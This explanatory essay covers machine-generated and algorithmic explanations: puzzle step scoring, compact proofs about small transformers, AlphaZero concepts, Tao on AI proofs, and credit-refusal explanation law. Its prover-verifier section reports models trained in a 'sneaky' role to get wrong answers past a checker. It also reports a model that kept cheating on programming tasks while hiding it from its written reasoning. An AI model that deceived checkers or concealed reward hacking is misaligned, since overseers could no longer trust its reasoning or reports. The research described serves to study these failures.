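Even a complete and correct derivation can be hard to follow if its steps are too big. Bart Bogaerts, Tias Guns and colleagues worked on this problem in *Step-Wise Explanations of Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2020), using logic puzzles of the kind found in magazines. In a small puzzle invented for illustration, Ida, Jon and Kim each have a different pet (cat, dog or parrot) and live in houses of different colours (red, green or blue). The clues are that Ida has the cat, whoever has the dog lives in the red house, and Kim lives in the green house.

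A computer can try all 36 arrangements and report the only one that fits. That proves the answer without showing anyone how to find it. A person could follow these steps instead:

1. Kim lives in the green house, so she doesn't live in the red one.
2. Whoever has the dog lives in the red house, so Kim doesn't have the dog.
3. Ida has the cat, so she doesn't have the dog either.
4. Somebody has the dog, so it must be Jon.
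5. Whoever has the dog lives in the red house, so Jon lives there.
6. That leaves the parrot for Kim and the blue house for Ida.

"Jon lives in the red house" would also have been a valid first step, but a reader would have had to combine all three clues to see it. Bogaerts and colleagues' program avoids such steps by scoring each possible inference. The score rises with the number of facts and clues involved, and rises sharply when a step combines several clues. The program repeatedly picks the lowest-scoring inference it can find.

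For steps that remain difficult, the program can add a second layer of explanation. It supposes that the step's conclusion is false and derives a contradiction in smaller steps. For example, a reader puzzled by step 2 could suppose that Kim does have the dog. Kim would then live in the red house, but she lives in the green one.

This method keeps all the accuracy of the original because nothing in the explanation is approximate. But the program has to search many combinations of clues and facts to find an easy step, and always taking the easiest next step can make the series longer than necessary. The researchers also set the difficulty scores themselves instead of measuring which steps people found hard. Easy steps help only when there are few enough of them to read, and the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples would be too long for anyone to read in any order.

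### Short proofs about a neural network

People can prove things about a neural network even though it doesn't reason from agreed rules. The simplest way to prove that it is accurate is to run it on every possible input, but for most networks this would take far too long, and it wouldn't explain how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues tried to write shorter proofs by first working out how the network works.

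Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, few enough to test them all and find a network's exact accuracy. The researchers had also worked out that, roughly, a network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. A proof can use this to cover many inputs at once, by calculating how much the smaller numbers could interfere at worst.

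Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of building such proofs. The shorter proofs generally guaranteed less. For example, a short proof might guarantee only that a network is right on at least 80% of inputs when it is actually right on nearly all of them. Proofs based on a more faithful account of the network gave guarantees closer to its true accuracy. Researchers can therefore test an explanation of a network by looking at both the length of a proof based on it and the strength of the guarantee. A short proof based on a misunderstanding of the network will guarantee very little.

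The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 such errors, each of at most 0.01 in either direction. If they are random, they mostly cancel out, and the total will typically be about 0.06. A proof that doesn't examine them one by one has to allow for a total as large as 1.

Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the test later in 2024 to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects, for which there are 14,400 possible pairs. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and checking the guarantee was about three times as fast as trying every pair. They could not get a useful guarantee from earlier explanations of such networks, even though those explanations had seemed convincing. All these networks are tiny, however. Every unexplained detail weakens the guarantee, so a useful one will be much harder to obtain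 for a large language model.

### Teaching people a concept they didn't have

A lemma is useful only to a reader who understands its terms. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, may rely on patterns that chess players have no word for. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (Lisa Schut and colleagues, PNAS, 2025) describes a search for such patterns.

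The researchers started with positions in which AlphaZero preferred one line of play to another. They compared the network's internal numbers along the two lines and looked for combinations of those numbers, called directions, that consistently separated the better line from the worse. They treated each direction as a candidate concept and kept only those more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. They also required that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn the concept from examples, since a concept that can't be taught to another program is unlikely to help a person.

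Four leading grandmasters next tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's choices and finally tried new positions, all without a verbal definition of the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% | 42 |
| Second | 33% | 58% | 25 |
| Third | 25% | 42% | about 17 |
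| Fourth | 38% | 44% | 6 |

All four improved, which is impressive for players who already knew chess theory very well. But the numbers are small, and one extra correct answer out of 16 would account for the last gain. There was also no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with this type of position.

The grandmasters learned to choose AlphaZero's move more often, but a concept doesn't prove that the move is best, and AlphaZero has no such proof either. This approach teaches people some of the system's ability without the derivation. That may suit a doctor learning from a diagnostic system, but it would not satisfy a patient who wanted to know whether a particular diagnosis was correct.

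### Training a model to write checkable answers

All these methods start with a finished proof or a trained model. Another option is to train the model to be easier to follow. Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, expects AI systems to produce unreadable proofs because their training rewards them for satisfying a proof checker, which doesn't test readability.

Developers can change the reward, though, as Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school arithmetic problems. They first found that rewarding a model only for correct answers made its written solutions harder to check. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging the heavily trained model's solutions as they did judging a less trained model's.

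They then set up a game in which a small model, the verifier, learned to judge whether a solution was correct. A larger model played two roles, earning rewards in the helpful role for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and in the "sneaky" role for wrong ones that it accepted. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones.

The helpful solutions also became easier for people to judge, although only the verifier had taken part in the training. But training for both correctness and ease of checking improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone. People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as training went on, so a model with the wrong goal can use the same skill to make errors look convincing.

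DeepSeek's developers faced a milder version of this trade-off in 2025. Their R1 model tended to mix languages in its written reasoning, and rewarding it for using one language slightly reduced its performance. In 2026 Yegon Kim and Juho Lee proposed avoiding the loss by dividing the work between two models. One learns only to find correct answers, and the other learns to rewrite the first model's solutions to make them easier to check.

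The rewritten solution is then a post-hoc explanation. This does little harm in arithmetic, because a reader can check the solution wherever it came from. It is riskier when the reader wants to know what influenced the model. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2025 that pressure on a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less faithful. When they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

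### Why Tao expects the last stages to be slow

A readable text may still be a long way from understanding. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, divides the solving of a mathematical problem into five stages:

1. Generation: someone finds a proof.
2. Verification: a person or a program confirms that it is correct.
3. Exposition: someone writes it up so that other mathematicians can follow it.
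4. Digestion: referees accept it, and mathematicians absorb it into their own work.
5. Canonicalization: the result enters the textbooks in its natural generality, with the right proof in place of the first one and with its connections to neighbouring results.

AI has greatly accelerated the first two. Tao thinks its record on the third is mixed, because its texts often explain trivial points at length and the new idea too briefly. He expects them to improve but warns that a polished AI proof may be "easy to read and hard to learn from". When human authors struggle with a step, they tend to leave signs of it, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, which show readers where to slow down. Tao shows a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered with frustrated notes when he was young. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. Difficulty scores like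 those in Bogaerts and colleagues' program might restore some of these signs, since an author could print them beside the steps.

Tao gives different reasons why the last two stages, digestion and canonicalization, are slow. Authors and their tools can encourage digestion but can't do it themselves, because other people have to learn the result and decide what it is worth. Digestion also depends on referees, who are unpaid and get little credit. Canonicalization also requires broad agreement about which version of a result belongs in the textbooks. Tao considers this the most valuable stage, because many applications become possible only afterwards. AI systems have benefited from it too, because they learned their mathematics from the resulting textbooks.

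The case for faster progress is strong at the third stage. Tao himself cites First Proof, a project that gave AI systems available in May 2026 ten research problems whose solutions had never been online. Experts graded the answers for exposition as well as correctness, and for seven problems at least one answer was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. In November, it took five days to turn 17 million lines of Lean into an edition meant for readers. AI systems that can answer questions about a proof may also shorten the time each mathematician needs to digest it, and those that can rewrite a proof so drastically may help find the version that belongs in a textbook.

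Part of Tao's argument still holds. If digesting a proof means that mathematicians can use its ideas, somebody has to learn them, and few people know enough to start on a proof that draws on many fields. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao ranked the Riemann result as the least "digested" of three new results (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The most digested was a proof about fluids that people could already read. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas in the Riemann proof (*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026).

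People may also have less reason to do that work once they know the answer. Tao (2026) raised this worry about the Navier-Stokes problem five days before OpenAI announced its solution. Engineers didn't need the answer to model fluids, so much of the problem's value lay in the mathematics people might develop while solving it. An AI solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate the rest*, proposes giving people who find a compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit traditionally given for proving open problems.

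Tao would go further and treat a proof as incomplete, even if a checker has accepted it, until a person can explain it properly. His test is whether its authors can give experts a clear talk about it. Some AI-assisted work already comes close to passing. According to Gamburd, Tristan Buckmaster explained the main ideas of his and Alpöge's work on fluids to Tao in half an hour by telephone. The three-step outline of the Riemann proof would take less time, but Rubinstein's 265 pages don't yet contain an answer for a listener who asks why the first step holds.

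## What must a person affected by a decision be told?

When a bank refuses someone credit, they need an explanation while they can still act on it. European data protection law and US credit law both entitle them to one. Neither requires the bank to disclose all the reasoning behind its decision, and the two laws differ in what it must disclose instead.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The leading European case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. It began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in court as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments.

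CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it, and the company sued, arguing that a trade secret protected anything it had not already told her. It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court found that this did not let her understand how the company had arrived at her score. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that decision, ruled that the company had done enough, although it had told her nothing more. CK then challenged the city's ruling in Vienna's administrative court.

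The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least four things:

- the data about her that the company had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula that produced the score
- the value the company gave her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted her to get a list of the scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the explanation was true. She had good reason to check, because the information the company had sent her showed a very good credit standing, while the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month, so even a perfect explanation of the good score would not have explained the refusal.

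### What the Court decided

On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so a merely plausible account isn't enough. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. A company can't meet that requirement just by sending a complex formula or describing every step, and it can't refuse to explain a system because the system is complex. The ruling doesn't stop a court from ordering a company to hand over a formula in addition to the explanation.

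The Court reasoned that people can't properly exercise their rights over an automated decision without understanding the reasons for it. The GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. When a company makes such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, that person can ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the result. They also have a separate right to see the data, which they can use to check whether the data are correct.

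The Court suggested that, for a credit score, it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This was only an option for the Vienna court to consider. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release, notes that the Court of Justice interprets the law and leaves the dispute to the national court. But the Court of Justice did say that if the real assessment differed from the "equal weighting" one, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached the real one.

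A bank can easily give a faithful and concise explanation of a decision based on four rules, but it can't briefly describe everything a model did with 300 facts. The Court did not say how much the bank may leave out.

### Who sees the trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if that access would reveal a trade secret. The Court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion. If a company believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or somebody else's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

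This arrangement lets someone compare the short explanation with the full method even if the applicant never sees that method. It is a sensible way to address unfaithful explanations, but it is slow. More than five years passed between the federal court's decision and the Court's ruling, and few people would pursue a case for that long over a phone contract.

### Principal reasons in US credit law

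The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required US lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the Senate report on the 1976 amendments, which gave two purposes for this requirement. It would discourage discrimination, because lenders would have to explain their decisions, and it would tell applicants what counted against them, such as a recent change of job or too much debt.

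Regulation B, which implements the act, requires a lender's statement to be specific and give the principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low. *Comment for 1002.9*, in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must disclose every principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant can't see why it matters.

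But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary doesn't set a number of reasons but says that more than four are "not likely to be helpful". If five factors mattered about equally, the lender has to either list more than four or decide that one of the five was not principal. The word "principal" is as open to interpretation as "good character" was for the programmers who encoded the citizenship law.

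In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they could not excuse a missing or inaccurate reason by saying their model was too complicated to understand. In a note, it added that post-hoc methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to confirm the approximation is accurate. According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the bureau withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with a later one about sample forms.

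The withdrawal removed the bureau's guidance on the rule but not the rule itself. The bureau did amend Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three principal changes, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal. But one may make those reasons less useful, because it removed the provisions that supported claims against lending rules that look neutral but harm one group more than others. An applicant who learns from her letter that a lender uses such a rule might now have a weaker case against it.

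Some states require more. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado will have to disclose that they used AI, show a refused customer all the data it used, and give her a way to correct mistakes.

### When a person makes the final decision

The GDPR right that CK relied on covers decisions made by a machine alone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that a score can itself count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. So a company that only supplies the score may have to provide the explanation.

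Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make with the help of an AI system. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide for companies, anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that uses the system, not its developer, must provide the explanation. The right covers only "high-risk" uses listed in Annex III, which include credit assessment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also applies only where no other EU law already gives the same right.

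It is not entirely clear when people can start using Article 86. A 2026 European Union amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the act until 2 December 2027 for systems on the list. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the act's general starting date. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. A bank could argue that Article 86 covers nothing until those rules apply, because no system is legally high-risk before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list, which already exists.

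The postponed sections also require developers to give their customers the information they need to explain a system. Until December 2027, a bank may therefore have to explain a model it bought without having a right under the act to the information it needs to do so.

### One application under both laws

Suppose the bank with four rules refuses the woman from the first example automatically. To satisfy the GDPR, the bank could write:

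*We used your income, your existing repayments, the repayment on this loan and whether you have a guarantor. Without a guarantor, we refuse anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of income. Yours would be 45%. You would have got the loan with a guarantor or an income of €2,250.*

This is short and accurate. Under US law, the bank could write just "repayments in relation to income; no guarantor", which is also accurate, but she would not learn about the 40% limit or how close she was to it. "Income too low" would probably satisfy neither law, because it leaves out her debts and the guarantor.

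Suppose the bank uses a points system with a pass mark of 100, and she scores 65 (both figures are invented). The CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. The bank can look for the factors on which she fell furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
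|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 15 | 22 | 30 |
| Existing debts | 10 | 22 | 20 |
| Savings | 12 | 17 | 26 |
| Time in job | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 19 | 16 |

If the bank gives two reasons, the first method produces existing debts and length of residence, and the second produces income and savings. The two letters share no reasons, although she, her score and the system are the same. SHAP's scores also depended on the comparison customer. If the bank gives four reasons, both methods produce the same four, so the longer letter is also more reliable in this case.

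She can't learn from either letter how to pass. Even if clearing all her debts raised that factor from 10 points to 30, she would have 85 points and the bank would still refuse her.

### What a counterfactual leaves out

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have changed the decision, such as "With a guarantor you would have got the loan." Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2018 that companies give people these explanations, because doing so doesn't require disclosing how a model works. Wachter had argued earlier that the GDPR contained no general right to an explanation, but the Court of Justice has since ruled that it gives people a "genuine" right to one.

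A program finds a counterfactual for an applicant x by searching for the closest set of facts x′ that the model f would approve. In symbols, it minimises the distance d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = approve. The bank can run the real model on x′ before it sends the letter, so the counterfactual it states can be exact even if the model uses 300 facts. Rao's impossibility claim concerns whole systems, so it doesn't rule out exact counterfactuals.

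The bank still has to choose how to measure distance. Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing each change by roughly how much that fact varies between people. If incomes typically vary by €500 and debt repayments by €400, earning €250 more counts as 0.5 and owing €100 less in repayments counts as 0.25. Because the second change is smaller, the bank would tell the applicant about her debts, although a pay rise might be easier for her. The bank could avoid much of this problem by listing several counterfactuals, but the letter would be longer.

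A true counterfactual may also reveal little about the reasoning. "With an income of €2,250 you would have got the loan" is true of all these banks:

- The first is the bank with four rules.
- The second requires everyone to earn at least €2,250.
- The third requires women to earn at least €2,250 and men at least €1,900.

All three banks could send her the same sentence, though she should respond to each differently. Reducing her debts could also get her the loan at the first bank, but it wouldn't help at the second. At the third she should consult a lawyer, because a man with her income would have got the loan.

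For this reason, a counterfactual alone should rarely satisfy the Court's ruling. The Court also said that the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. If the third bank had to list that data, its letter would include "sex", and she would know what to ask about.

Counterfactuals also describe only the system that made the decision. If the bank changes its rules before she applies again, a guarantor may no longer help. If she changes jobs to earn more, a model that counts time in a job may give her a lower score.

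### Babic and Cohen's objection

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that post-hoc explanations do not give people what laws on explanation are meant to provide. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People want an explanation so that they can plan what to do next, learn the actual reasons for a decision, and judge whether anyone deserves blame.
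2. Programs such as LIME only imitate the black box's outputs, so the factors they name need not be the ones that produced the decision.
3. A company that presents those factors as its reasons is therefore giving a rationalisation.

Babic and Cohen call such programs "insincere-by-design". They also object that the explanations are not unique. Someone has to choose how to measure error, closeness and complexity, and mathematics doesn't determine those choices.

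Courts reviewing government agencies already distinguish the actual reasons for a decision from reasons offered later. Babic and Cohen cite *SEC v. Chenery*, a 1943 decision in which the US Supreme Court held that judges may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. A better reason that the agency's lawyers think of afterwards doesn't count. A bank that runs LIME after a refusal and copies the results into a letter is in much the same position as those lawyers.

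Babic and Cohen prefer models that people can read, even though these will sometimes be less accurate. They think it is better to face that trade-off openly than to settle for the "fool's gold" of post-hoc explanations.

Their objection is strongest against a US-style list of principal reasons taken from an approximation of the model, since the law requires the actual reasons. It is weaker against counterfactuals that the bank has tested on the real model, because those are true of the model and can guide what an applicant does next. But a tested counterfactual doesn't explain why the model treats guarantors as it does, so it helps little in deciding whether the bank deserves blame.

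### What an applicant needs to contest a decision

One reply to Babic and Cohen is that a person can often contest a decision without seeing its full derivation, or even a complete account of the reasons for it. The information she needs depends on her objection.

| Her objection | What she needs |
|---|---|
| A figure is wrong | The data the bank used |
| The bank misapplied its rule | The rule and her own figures |
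| The rule is unreasonable or unlawful | The rule |
| The explanation is untrue | Someone with access to the system who can test it |

The first objection is the easiest to support. The applicant whose income a clerk entered as €2,000 instead of €2,600 could spot the mistake in a list of data. She could also spot it in the counterfactual, because a bank that says she needed €2,250 can't have known that she earns €2,600. CK's case called for the last kind of objection, and the Court's arrangement for trade secrets gives judges and authorities the access they need to examine it.

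The reply works well for the bank with four rules. If the bank uses a learned model with 300 facts, it may have no rule short enough to send, so the applicant can't easily make the second or third objection. Babic and Cohen are right that in that case she gets less than the phrase "procedure and principles actually applied" suggests.

People with access to the model can still test for particular faults. To look for sex discrimination, an expert could change only the applicant's sex and run the model again. If the decision changes, the applicant has strong evidence of discrimination, even if no one has read the derivation. If it doesn't, the model may still be inferring her sex from other facts, such as her occupation. An authority would have to compare the decisions on thousands of customers to find that out, and a letter to one customer wouldn't contain those decisions.
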